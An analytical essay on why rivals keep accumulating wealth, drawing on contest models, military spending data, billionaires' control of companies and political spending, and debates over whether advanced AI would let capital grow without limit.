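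The more decisive an advantage is, the more both sides spend. *The Power of Money* (Schroyen and Treich, 2016) cites estimates of this decisiveness, *m*, from battles. They are about 0.70 for seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 for the Second World War.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Share won by a side that spends twice as much | Part of its resources each equal rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% | 20% |
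| 0.70 | 62% | 41% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 3.42 | 91% | 77% |

The battle estimates measure how much a larger force helps once fighting has begun, not how much a larger military budget helps a country over decades of peace.

Wealth gives little protection in this model. Suppose one side has 120 units, the other has 80, and *m* is 1. Each spends 50 on fighting, which is 42% of the richer side's resources and 63% of the poorer side's. They produce 100 units between them and receive 50 each, so the richer side loses its whole advantage. This result gives Hirshleifer (1991), *The Paradox of Power*, its title. Poorer contenders have reason to devote a larger share of their resources to fighting, and richer ones pull ahead only if conflict is decisive enough. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, gives the example of invaders from Central Asia who conquered richer and more settled societies from the Roman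 world to China. He warns against taking the result too literally, because richer sides usually become more powerful in models where people dislike risk or the two sides produce different goods.

The paradox is a problem for the claim that rivalry makes everyone accumulate. If the richer side saves another 100 units, each side spends 25 more on fighting and has 25 more to consume, so the saver keeps only a quarter of what it saved. Hobbes similarly warned later in *The Leviathan* that anyone who plants, sows or builds can expect others to come and take the results. Fear of rivals can therefore discourage people from building up wealth that others could seize. It encourages accumulation only when a larger economy makes its owner harder to defeat, for example because the rival has already committed everything it has.

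Hirshleifer's rivals also always want more to consume, so his model doesn't by itself show that contented people would compete. Suppose each side has 100 units but needs only 10 to have everything it wants. If the two sides divide their output according to strength, small and equal forces leave each with far more than it needs, and neither has a reason to build more. But if they expect a war in which the loser gets nothing, combined output beyond 10 units is useless to both, while a better chance of winning is still valuable. With *m* = 1, each side would put 95 units into fighting, compared with 50 for rivals who always want more to consume. If each had 1,000 units, it would put 995 into fighting.

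Contented rivals can fight harder than greedy ones because they have no other use for their surplus. But if each knew the other was also content, neither would have a reason to start a war.

### When the prize stays the same size

The economist Gordon Tullock studied a different contest, in which rivals compete for a prize of fixed value *V*. When two equal rivals each spend *F*, one more unit of spending raises a rival's chance of winning by *m*/(4*F*). That increase is worth *mV*/(4*F*) and costs one unit, so they stop when *F* = *mV*/4. With *m* = 1, each rival spends a quarter of the prize's value.

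If two companies compete for a licence worth $100 million, each spends $25 million on lobbying, whether the company itself is worth $200 million or $200 billion. Together they waste half the licence's value, but the contest matters less to them as they grow. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* show that wealth matters only if one rival can't afford the $25 million. A company with $9 million would spend all of it, and its richer rival would need to spend only $21 million.

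Whether spending has a ceiling depends on whether the stakes grow with wealth. They clearly do when a rival can take everything its opponent owns, and they may when the prize is something money can't buy. Schroyen and Treich studied rivals for whom each extra dollar is worth less than the last. As such a rival gets richer, it gives up less by spending a dollar on the contest, but it also gains less from a cash prize. For some preferences the two effects cancel exactly. If the prize is prestige or victory for a cause, only the first effect remains, so when both rivals grow richer, they spend more.

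The second case is easy to calculate with logarithmic preferences. If victory is worth as much to each side as having 2.7 times as much money to spend, and *m* is 1, each side spends a fifth of its wealth on the contest, however rich it is. As both sides get richer, the prize stays the same, but each will give up more money for it. An ideological struggle between two billionaires could therefore absorb far more money than a struggle over a mine.

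### Evidence from military spending

States are a good test of these models, because no world government protects them from each other. Their military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). That was the highest total SIPRI had recorded, and 41% more than in 2016 after inflation. It was also 2.5% of world output, the highest share since 2009.

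The share was more than twice as high in the early 1960s, although the world now spends far more in total. Inflation-adjusted figures in Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of Global Defense Spending* (2026) show that total spending fell after the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of the main rivals. Rivalry therefore does not always push spending as high as countries can afford.

| | Real growth in military spending, 2016–25 | Share of output, 2016 | Share of output, 2025 |
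|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China | 62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | 12% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| Germany | 118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Poland | 207% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Russia | 96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Ukraine | 1,501% | 3.7% | 40% |
| World | 41% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

China's figures look most like Hirshleifer's model. Its economy and military spending grew at about the same rate, so military spending stayed at 1.7% of output. At a constant share, military spending doubles whenever the economy does, so demand has no ceiling. American and Saudi military spending grew more slowly than output, which is closer to what we would expect if the stakes were fixed.

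The biggest increases in military spending followed threats rather than wealth. SIPRI attributes the rise in Europe mainly to the war between Russia and Ukraine and to doubts about whether the United States would defend its allies. Ukraine, which could lose everything, now spends 40% of its output on the military, while Russia, which started the war and has much less to lose, spends 7.5%. Ukraine can afford this partly because its partners contributed $52.2 billion to its budget in 2025.

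Most countries spend far less than Hirshleifer's model predicts for a struggle over everything. His formula gives a spending share of 2.5% only if *m* is about 0.026, which would mean that doubling one's forces raises one's chance of winning only from 50% to 50.4%. It seems more likely that states can't take most of what their rivals produce. If *m* is 1 and each side can seize only 5% of the other's output, a modified version of the model also gives a share of 2.5%. Both calculations are rough, because the model has two rivals, while there are nearly 200 states and many alliances.

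Military budgets also leave out some of what states do to compete. SIPRI doesn't count civil defence, for instance. A government may support steelworks, shipyards or scientific research partly because they would help in a war. If so, rivalry creates more demand for wealth than the military share suggests.

### What keeps rivalries small

Cheap defence is one of the most effective limits on this demand. If a wall costs much less than the army needed to break through it, a state can protect itself without matching its rival's spending. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) distinguish fortifications from offensive weapons and examine whether there can be an equilibrium in which nobody buys offensive weapons and all property is secure. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is also milder when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

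*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues that extra arms improve a state's chances in a war most when neither attack nor defence has the advantage. A small force is enough to deter an attack if defence is much easier. If attack is much easier, striking first matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states spend less on arms but are more likely to fight. The paper also notes that leaders have often overestimated how easy attacking would be, as Austria-Hungary did when it invaded Serbia in 1914.

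Fortifications aren't always purely defensive either. The Five Power Treaty of 1922, famous for limiting the size of navies, also banned new fortifications in the Pacific, according to the World Peace Foundation. Forts there would have protected the bases from which outside powers could threaten Japan.

A state can also stop short of matching its rival if it has enough force to deter an attack. A country whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike can destroy an attacker's cities whether the attacker has 500 missiles or 5,000. But the number of weapons that would survive depends on what the rival builds, so the need for a sufficient force can start an arms race. The United States already has a large nuclear arsenal, but it still allocated $9.9 billion to its new Columbia-class nuclear-armed submarines in 2025, according to SIPRI.

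More military spending may add little deterrence. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro find that sharp increases reduce the risk of conflict only modestly. A frightened government may respond to this small effect by spending more, even though it is a reason to spend less.

Whether rivals can live without weapons depends on how strength affects the outcome of a conflict. In the models above, only the ratio between the two sides' forces matters, so a single soldier would defeat an unarmed country. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed that the difference between the forces might matter instead. A weak side can then keep something, because it has places to hide and the victor gets tired or distracted. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 100 and the first unit of force raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point. That increase is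 worth 1, which is no more than the unit costs, so neither side arms.

In the same example, growing wealth could end the peace. If the prize rose to 1,000, the first unit of force would be worth ten times its cost, and staying unarmed would no longer be stable. Ewerhart (2021) showed in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that this kind of contest has a single equilibrium, which can be peace, submission, insurgency or war.

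Rivals who are already armed have good reasons not to fight. If two evenly matched rivals have 100 units to divide and a war would destroy 20 of them, each can expect 40 from fighting and 50 from an equal split. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that most people would rather have a certain share than gamble on winning everything. But both sides still have a reason to arm, because the share each can demand in a settlement depends on its strength. The result is a cold war, in which both sides keep buying weapons without fighting.

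Treaties can reduce that cost if each side can check that the other is complying. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks and other weapons used to seize and hold territory, and the World Peace Foundation calls it a temporary success. The naval treaty of 1922 also broke down, after Japan became dissatisfied with its share of ships. Fearon finds that states can agree to arm less, but only if neither becomes so weak that the other is tempted to attack. Jervis thought cooperation was more likely when being cheated would do little harm and each side expected the other to cooperate. Inspections help with both, because they give a state time to respond before a violation becomes dangerous.

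Alliances let countries share the cost of defence. A small member that trusts its allies can spend much less than it would need to protect itself alone. In 2025, NATO's members agreed to raise their spending target from 2% of output to 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% going to the armed forces and the rest to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure.

Inside a country, people rely mostly on courts and police to protect their property from rivals. Skaperdas notes that if property were perfectly secure, nobody would need guns and everyone could put all their resources into production. A billionaire in a country with reliable courts doesn't have to hire as many bodyguards as her neighbour, though she may still spend money to influence the laws that protect her fortune.

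A struggle can also end when somebody wins. In Hirshleifer's model (*Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, 1995), rivals can go on competing without a ruler only if extra fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns and everyone has enough to survive. Otherwise the system may give way to a hierarchy. Japan's warlords fought for more than a century before three of them in turn united the country around 1600. More than 250 years of peace followed. A ruler who has defeated every rival no longer needs to accumulate wealth for protection, unless new rivals appear.

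Defence therefore creates demand without a ceiling when each rival can take most of what the other owns, being stronger brings a lasting advantage, and no court or treaty can stop them. Spending levels off if the amount rivals could take stays the same or a fixed amount of protection is enough. Ukraine is close to the situation without a ceiling, and most other states today are somewhere between the two. A race to build AI would be closer to having no ceiling if the winner could use its lead to disarm or dispossess everyone else.

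## Do the very rich use their wealth to hold off rivals?

If rich people accumulate wealth because they fear rivals, they should use some of it to defend themselves: to fight for control of their companies, influence politicians who could tax or regulate them, and protect their fortunes. They spend money on all three, but only control of companies seems to tie up a large part of a great fortune.

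### Votes in a company

Shareholders elect a company's board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive, even if she founded the company. Most companies give each share one vote. If everyone votes, a founder with 13% of the shares needs about 43% of the other shareholders' votes to win, one with 25% needs a third, and one with more than half needs none.

In July 2025, when Elon Musk owned about 13% of Tesla, he told investors he worried that activist shareholders could easily oust him (Fortune, 2025). On Tesla's next earnings call, on 22 October, he linked this worry to the humanoid robots that Tesla plans to build by the million. He asked whether, after building an "enormous robot army", he could "just be ousted at some point in the future" (The Autopian). He said this was the only problem he wanted his new pay award to solve, and added that "it's not like I'm going to go spend the money"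 (AlphaStreet transcript).

Musk wanted a percentage of Tesla's votes in the "mid-20s". He said on an earnings call that this would give him a strong influence, but "not so much that I can't be fired if I ..." (Bloomberg, *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan*, 2025).

Shareholders approved the award two weeks later with over 75% support. It could give Musk up to $1 trillion in stock over ten years, or $878 billion after payments he must make, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's $1T Tesla pay plan wins shareholder approval* (2025). To receive all of it, he must meet targets that include delivering a million robots and raising Tesla's value to $8.5 trillion. Tesla valued the award at $132.3 billion when it was granted, and Musk received no cash or unlocked shares in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026).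 His stake has since risen to about 22% anyway, because he regained an older pay award that a court had cancelled.

Musk was asking for the largest pay award in corporate history, so he had an obvious reason to say he didn't want the money. But he also said Tesla had looked for a way to give him shares with extra votes and found that a company can't create them once it has gone public. If so, he could get more votes only by owning more of Tesla, whether or not he wanted the money.

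Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, infers that Musk really wants total control, although this contradicts what Musk said about being fired. The boards of Tesla and SpaceX have been considering a merger, which Dow expects to dilute everyone's holdings except Musk's. Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that the companies had made some progress but had not reached an agreement, according to 金融界's *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

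When each share carries one vote, keeping control of a company can require holding a fortune that the owner never intends to spend. A shareholder with a quarter of the votes in a $1 trillion company owns $250 billion of stock. If the company's value rises to $8.5 trillion, that stake is worth about $2.1 trillion. A founder who sells shares loses votes, whether she spends the money or gives it away.

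A founder can also lose influence without selling anything, because companies issue new shares to raise money and pay employees. Suppose she owns 25 of a company's 100 shares, and the company issues 25 more to other people. Her votes fall from 25% to 20% of the total, and she has to buy more than six of the new shares to get back to 25%. A founder who only wants to keep the influence she has may therefore need to keep acquiring shares.

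### Control without the fortune

A company that plans ahead can separate votes from wealth. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this in the filing for its stock market listing in October 2026. A company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold a single "Class F" share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Public shareholders will divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they own, and issuing new stock can't dilute the founders' votes.

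The founders' control has limits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects a majority of the board. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, Anthropic will divide the Class F votes in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

*Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company in August. With one vote per share, he would have had little power in a shareholder vote. Under the new rules, each founder can keep a say over the controlling share even after giving away 98% of their stock. All seven founders have pledged to give away most of theirs.

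The filing discloses the voting rules, but people can only infer why the founders wanted them. The founders may fear that investors would push the company to put profit ahead of safety, or they may like being in charge. Either motive would lead them to keep the votes, but they could do that without keeping the money.

Such arrangements are becoming common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. As more founders get extra votes, fewer need an enormous fortune to protect their position. But a founder who gives away her shares and keeps her votes can still have the company reinvest everything it earns, so the company may keep accumulating wealth after she has stopped.

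### Spending on elections

Americans can give a candidate only $3,500 per election. But since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, they have been able to give any amount to super PACs, political committees that operate independently of candidates' campaigns. Twenty people put more than $2 billion into the 2026 federal elections, according to *New York Times* figures cited in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026). The table lists five of the largest donors, using the research group OpenSecrets' count of spending outside the candidates' campaigns. Official filings so far only go up to 14 October, so the final sums will be larger.

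| Donor | Outside spending | Main focus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $445.5 million | Republicans, especially in the Texas Senate race | Lost in Texas |
| Richard Uihlein | $142 million | Republicans in Congress | Democrats won both chambers |
| Jeff Yass | $109 million | Republican candidate for governor of Ohio | Lost |
| Miriam Adelson | $66.1 million | Republicans in close Senate races | Democrats won the Senate |
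| Michael Bloomberg | $57.9 million | Democrats in the House, gun safety | Democrats won the House |

*Billionaires Buying Elections* (Welch, 2026) counted $1.7 billion in political spending from about 170 billionaire families between January 2025 and late August 2026, already 70% more than billionaires spent on the entire 2022 midterms. Welch works for a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) found that organised labour has disappeared from the 40 largest midterm donors since *Citizens United*, while newer industries such as cryptocurrency have moved up.

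The sums are tiny relative to the donors' wealth. Musk had $890 billion at the start of December, according to InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026), which relays the *Forbes* ranking. His spending on the midterms came to 0.05% of that. His fortune grew by $22 billion in November, so on average he gained as much every 15 hours as he had spent on the elections.

Welch's 170 families gave 0.04% of their combined wealth of more than $4 trillion to politics. If that wealth earned 5% a year, they gave about 0.5% of their income, compared with the 2.5% of output that the world's states spend on their armed forces. Less wealthy donors can give a much larger share of their wealth. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to an AI industry group. A gift of that size would be 1.25% of a typical billionaire's $2 billion fortune, or 25 times the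 share that Musk spent.

Campaign records show who got the money but not why the donors gave it. Welch calls political spending a "savvy investment" and points to a recent $1 trillion tax cut for the richest Americans. That may fit some donors, since 69% of the families' money supported Republicans, but it fits Bloomberg poorly. He gave $24 million to a gun-safety group and supports a party that generally wants to tax people like him more. A donor who spends money on a cause is using her wealth to get something she wants rather than to defend that wealth.

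It is also unclear how much influence the money buys. The candidate who spends more wins up to 90% of the time, but *Billionaires are flooding the midterms with cash* (Lake, 2026) reports that strategists in both parties say this is more because donors back likely winners than because money wins elections. Musk could easily have spent ten times as much in Texas, but he had no reason to if he thought the extra money would hardly change the result. The same reasoning may explain why the richest people spend so little of their fortunes on politics.

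### The AI industry's war chests

The AI industry's political spending looks more like a contest between rivals. One network of super PACs, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First, favors stronger safeguards and receives significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

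Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The two networks spent about $23 million in total, and both could see the result as at least a partial defeat.

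A political fund may work best when the threat of spending it is enough. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the AI industry's strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge reserve and used it to punish candidates who opposed the crypto industry's preferred rules. If a politician decides not to introduce a bill because she fears $10 million of advertising against her, the donors get what they wanted without spending the money. Researchers can't easily measure this effect, because there is no record of the bill.

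The threat works only if the group can carry it out, and by the autumn Leading the Future had become cautious. It had started with around $100 million and still had just over $20 million after the election. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Politicians have little reason to fear advertisements from a group their voters dislike, however much money it has, and voters had turned against the AI industry. On election day they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

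### Wealth defence

In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters argued that the very rich throughout history have shared a need to defend their wealth, and that the wealth itself gives them the means. Medieval lords had castles and private armies because nobody else would protect their land. Where courts and police now protect property, the rich have disarmed and concentrate on what Winters called "income defence", which mostly means keeping their taxes low with the help of lawyers, accountants and lobbyists.

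These services can cost very little compared with what they save. An American estate of $1 billion faces a tax of nearly $400 million at the top rate of 40%. If advisers charged $10 million for a plan that halved the bill, the family would save about 20 times what it paid. The fee would be 1% of its fortune, paid once in a generation. The fees rich families actually pay are mostly private.

Federal lobbying spending is public, and OpenSecrets counted about $4.4 billion of it in 2024 from all sources, including companies, unions and charities. Even if Welch's 170 families had paid for all of it, they would have spent only about 0.1% of their wealth. Companies bear much of the cost of political influence on their owners' behalf. Corporations put a record $737 million into the 2026 midterms, according to Public Citizen's *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026).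 Some of this probably overlaps with Welch's figure, which includes companies that the families control.

Companies also pay for bodyguards. In 2023, Meta raised Mark Zuckerberg's allowance for his and his family's security to $14 million a year, about 0.006% of his current fortune of $218 billion. The cost depends on how many people might want to harm him, and it wouldn't double if his fortune did.

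### Is the fortune a reserve?

Together, these expenses probably come to less than 1% of a large fortune in most years. A billionaire who earns a 5% return could pay them and still grow richer, so the cost of defence can't explain why she has so much.

She might still want a large fortune in case of an emergency. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that she will need $20 billion at short notice to keep control of her company. On average this costs her $200 million a year, or 0.2% of a $100 billion fortune. But if she had set aside only $200 million, she would lose the company in an emergency. So she can spend little on defence and still need a large reserve, just as a family can need fire insurance for 50 years without having a fire.

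Musk paid about $44 billion for Twitter in 2022, roughly a hundred times what he spent on the 2026 midterms. He sold Tesla shares to help pay for it, which reduced his voting power at Tesla and contributed to the weak position there that he complained about in 2025.

Many founders keep nearly all their wealth in one company, which would be unwise if they wanted a reserve against rivals. When shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by 25% in November 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the company, lost $44 billion, or 25% of his fortune. A reserve like that shrinks just when its owner's company is in trouble and rivals are most likely to attack. Government bonds would be safer for Huang, but they wouldn't give him votes in Nvidia. Keeping the shares makes more sense for a founder who wants to keep control, put off tax or bet on her own company.

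Someone who keeps wealth in reserve against rivals should also need only a limited amount, unless the rivals keep growing. Musk is $513 billion richer than Jeff Bezos, who is second on the *Forbes* list, so if Musk wanted only to outbid any other person, he could have stopped long ago. But the opponents he complained about on the October 2025 call were index funds, which hold shares for millions of savers, and the firms that advise those funds on how to vote. Owning more of Tesla protects him against them in a way that being richer than Bezos doesn't.

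## Would advanced AI weaken the forces that now limit accumulation?

People who accumulate capital today need workers to make it useful. A factory owner who doubles her machines without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output, and if every owner does the same, they compete for the same workers and push up wages. Death, careless heirs and new rivals can break up a single fortune, but the need for workers limits what all owners together can gain by saving more, and advanced AI could remove that limit.

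### Why more capital earns a lower return

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The table shows what happens if owners accumulate more capital while the number of workers and the technology stay the same. Where machines need workers, I assume that a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use only 5% more machines per worker. Where machines replace workers, each new machine adds as much output as the last.

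| Amount of capital | Owners' income if machines need workers | Wages if machines need workers | Owners' income if machines replace workers | Wages if machines replace workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 times | 31 | 94 | 80 | 60 |
| 10 times | 10 | 146 | 400 | 60 |
| 100 times | 1 | 164 | 4,000 | 60 |

When machines need workers, an owner who doubles her capital gets richer, but if all owners double theirs, their combined income falls by more than a fifth. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to the owners of oases in a desert. Each can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less. In practice, new technology has kept creating uses for more capital, so capital and wages have grown together.

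In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that accumulation was already making inequality worse, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, and so pull further ahead until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts them. Accumulation raises the owners' share of income only if capital can replace labour fairly easily, and Trammell and Patel think that for most of history it couldn't. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They also point out that if machines had been able to multiply without more workers, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for centuries.

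Piketty's main evidence was that in the middle of the twentieth century, Britain and France had unusually little capital relative to their output, and capital owners' share of income also dipped. If capital and labour are poor substitutes, scarce capital should have earned a larger share. But both governments regulated capital heavily at the time, and the economist Matthew Rognlie found that the pattern reverses after excluding housing and properly accounting for wear and tear and changing prices. The episode is therefore ambiguous, and weak evidence against the many other estimates.

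### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel nevertheless expect Piketty to be right about the future. Once machines can do all the necessary work, owners could add more machines without running out of people to operate them. Accumulation would then no longer raise wages and lower returns enough to correct itself, and differences in wealth would turn into differences in income.

Those differences are already large. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth.

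Trammell and Patel expect income to become more unequal than that, because people own different things. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house doesn't help build or run robots. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, while the poorer half own 1%. Even if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of income and earned the same return, the income Gini might settle at around 0.95. That figure is an illustration, not an estimate. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

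Large investors would probably also earn higher returns than small ones, because they can afford better research and have easier access to private companies. Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to last, because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. Companies would also have little reason to list on a stock exchange if a few people owned nearly all the wealth. But AI could narrow the gap by valuing private companies for small investors or pooling their savings cheaply.

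Automation could also protect fortunes from what breaks them up today. New founders keep displacing old families on the rich lists, but if AI systems do the founders' work, the gains will go to whoever owns those systems. People who live much longer will pass on their fortunes less often, giving heirs fewer chances to squander them, and AI trustees might follow a founder's instructions more faithfully than her heirs would. In the earlier example, accumulators' wealth would have grown by 9% a year, but annual losses of four percentage points held it to 5%, the same rate as everyone else's. If AI cut those losses to one point, accumulators who started with 1% of all wealth would own half of it after about 163 years.

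Poor countries could lose their main way of catching up. For the past 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, because imported equipment and methods made their underused workers much more productive. If machines can run without workers, a large workforce won't attract investment. Some countries might still attract data centres with cheap energy, as the Gulf states do now, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income.

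### What more wealth could buy

Wealth today is a poor substitute for talent. In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the blogger L Rudolf L argues that AI will make human work matter less and make those who already hold power more effective. He gives the example of the Wright brothers, who had the resources of a bicycle shop and still beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. Someone with money now has to find exceptional people, outbid others for them and persuade them to care about the project. An AI that does research could be copied as many times as its owner could pay for, and it would work on whatever the owner chose.

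If he is right, the next billion dollars will buy much more than it does now. An owner could run hundreds of start-ups without finding hundreds of founders, and no employees could slow her down by striking. One reader objected that companies with far more money often lose to newcomers, and that the essay doesn't show why this would change. A possible answer is that newcomers often win because they have better people, an advantage that would shrink if everyone could rent the same AI. Good judgement about what to build could still matter, though, until AI supplies that too.

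It is less clear whether people would want so much more. In a comment on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, explained that by saying money won't matter after AGI, he means that saving money to spend then is a bad strategy. He thinks planets might cost what houses cost today, and that even small savings would easily satisfy most personal wants. Owning a whole planet instead of half of one would change a person's life much less than moving from a cheap apartment to a nice house does now.

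Another reader replied that twice the resources might let him live twice as long. That would make a planet worth almost twice as much as half a planet, provided that each extra year is worth as much as the last and that people have to pay for their own survival. If a person needs the same resources each year, living for 10,000 years instead of 1,000 takes ten times as much in total, so she may want a larger reserve without consuming any faster.

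A third reader thought people would want planets so they could turn them into computers and attach them to their own minds. This is a stronger reason to accumulate because it has no obvious stopping point and could start a race. People who made themselves smarter could earn more and buy further upgrades, while those who didn't might no longer be able to protect their interests, so even someone happy with her own mind would have a reason to upgrade it. The argument assumes that such upgrades are possible and keep working at ever larger scales, and nobody knows whether either is true.

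The readers also disagreed about how quickly extra wealth loses its value. One guessed that even the owner of a galaxy would try hard to double her resources if she had logarithmic preferences. Another suspected that personal comfort levels off faster than logarithmic preferences imply, since most people think going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year would improve their lives more than going from $1 billion to $2 billion. But new inventions, such as the smartphone, which nobody could buy in 1990, can make money more useful at every level of wealth.

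Kokotajlo agreed that people with views about how society should work, or what should happen to the galaxies, would still have uses for money. But he thought they could achieve more by spending it now, while few others are trying to influence AI. After AGI they would have to compete with everyone else who had saved.

### Who would buy what the machines make?

Some people fear that automation would shrink the economy by leaving workers with no money to spend. Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing, so demand is only 200 items a day even though the machines could produce 10,000.

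Imas turns this into a simple model. People spend some amount regardless of their income, plus a fraction of every dollar they receive. Workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 20. If workers receive 60% of income, people on average spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 cents, of each dollar. With 38 units of spending that doesn't depend on income, total output is

38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

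AI then cuts the workers' share to 5%, so average spending drops to 23.5 cents per dollar. Lower prices raise the fixed part of spending slightly, to 40, because people soon have enough of most goods. Output becomes

40 / (1 − 0.235) = 52.

The economy can produce more than before, but output falls by almost half. In this version of the model, nobody invests what the owners save. If the owners spent another 36.5 units on building data centres, output would stay at 100.

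Interest rates normally fall until someone borrows the savings to invest. But they can't fall far below zero, because savers could hold cash instead. In a fuller version of the model, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to prevent a slump. Imas thinks that is unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects, and calculates that output would otherwise fall to about 37. Patel can't imagine people with AGI not wanting to build more data centres to run it.

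Imas concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy, because too many things would have to go wrong at once. Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) quotes the financial firm Citadel, which similarly argues that a lasting slump in demand would require companies to adopt AI much faster, AI to replace nearly all labour, governments to do nothing, investment to absorb almost none of the savings, and computing power to grow without constraint.

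Owners who never feel they have enough make a slump less likely, because they keep spending on new projects when other rich people stop. But the economy would then produce what they want. In the example, output could stay at 100 while workers' income fell from 60 units to 5 and robot construction crews built data centres instead of homes. Imas therefore warns against judging AI's effect on people's welfare by total output.

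In a model by the economist Seth Benzell and his colleagues, AI can shrink the economy by reducing saving. Young workers' retirement savings pay for new capital, but automation lowers their wages, so they save less. In one simulation, national income rose by 7.8% at first but ended up 4.2% below where it started, after the capital stock had fallen by 65%. Benzell acknowledges in *Alex Imas*, an Empiricrafting interview he co-hosted, that one sufficiently patient group could undo this result. Capital would be so scarce that interest rates would be very high, and an endowment like Harvard's could grow rapidly by reinvesting its earnings.

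Persistent savers could therefore prevent either kind of slump. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) describes how they could also keep an investment boom going. AI shifts income towards owners who save a lot, their savings lower interest rates, and cheap borrowing supports more capital. In the model, the economy reaches this high-capital state only if investors are too optimistic for a while, but it can stay there after share prices fall.

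### Would the return on capital stay high?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the share of income that goes to owners of capital, perhaps to 70% or 80%. But he thinks it would reach 100% only under extreme assumptions. Savers want a return for waiting, say 3% a year, and the newest AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year, so a machine that costs $100 must earn about $33 a year to be worth buying. Capital can grow without limit only if each additional machine earns at least that much, however many there already are. A shortage of land or energy could eventually push a new machine's earnings below that level, and owners would stop adding more.

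The $33 is less of an obstacle than it seems. AI chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same price, and an owner who replaces her chips gets that improvement. Her total computing power can keep growing even as her old chips become worthless. Scarce land or energy could still eventually stop growth, but the extra income would then go to its owners, and workers might get none of it. Even if Albrecht is right, owners who received 80% of income would have far more to reinvest than they do today.

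Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that Albrecht asks how easily capital can replace labour in a scenario where it already has. That is a fair criticism of Albrecht's argument about full automation, but Albrecht is also interested in the decades before it, when workers would still be scarce and could still gain from additional machines.

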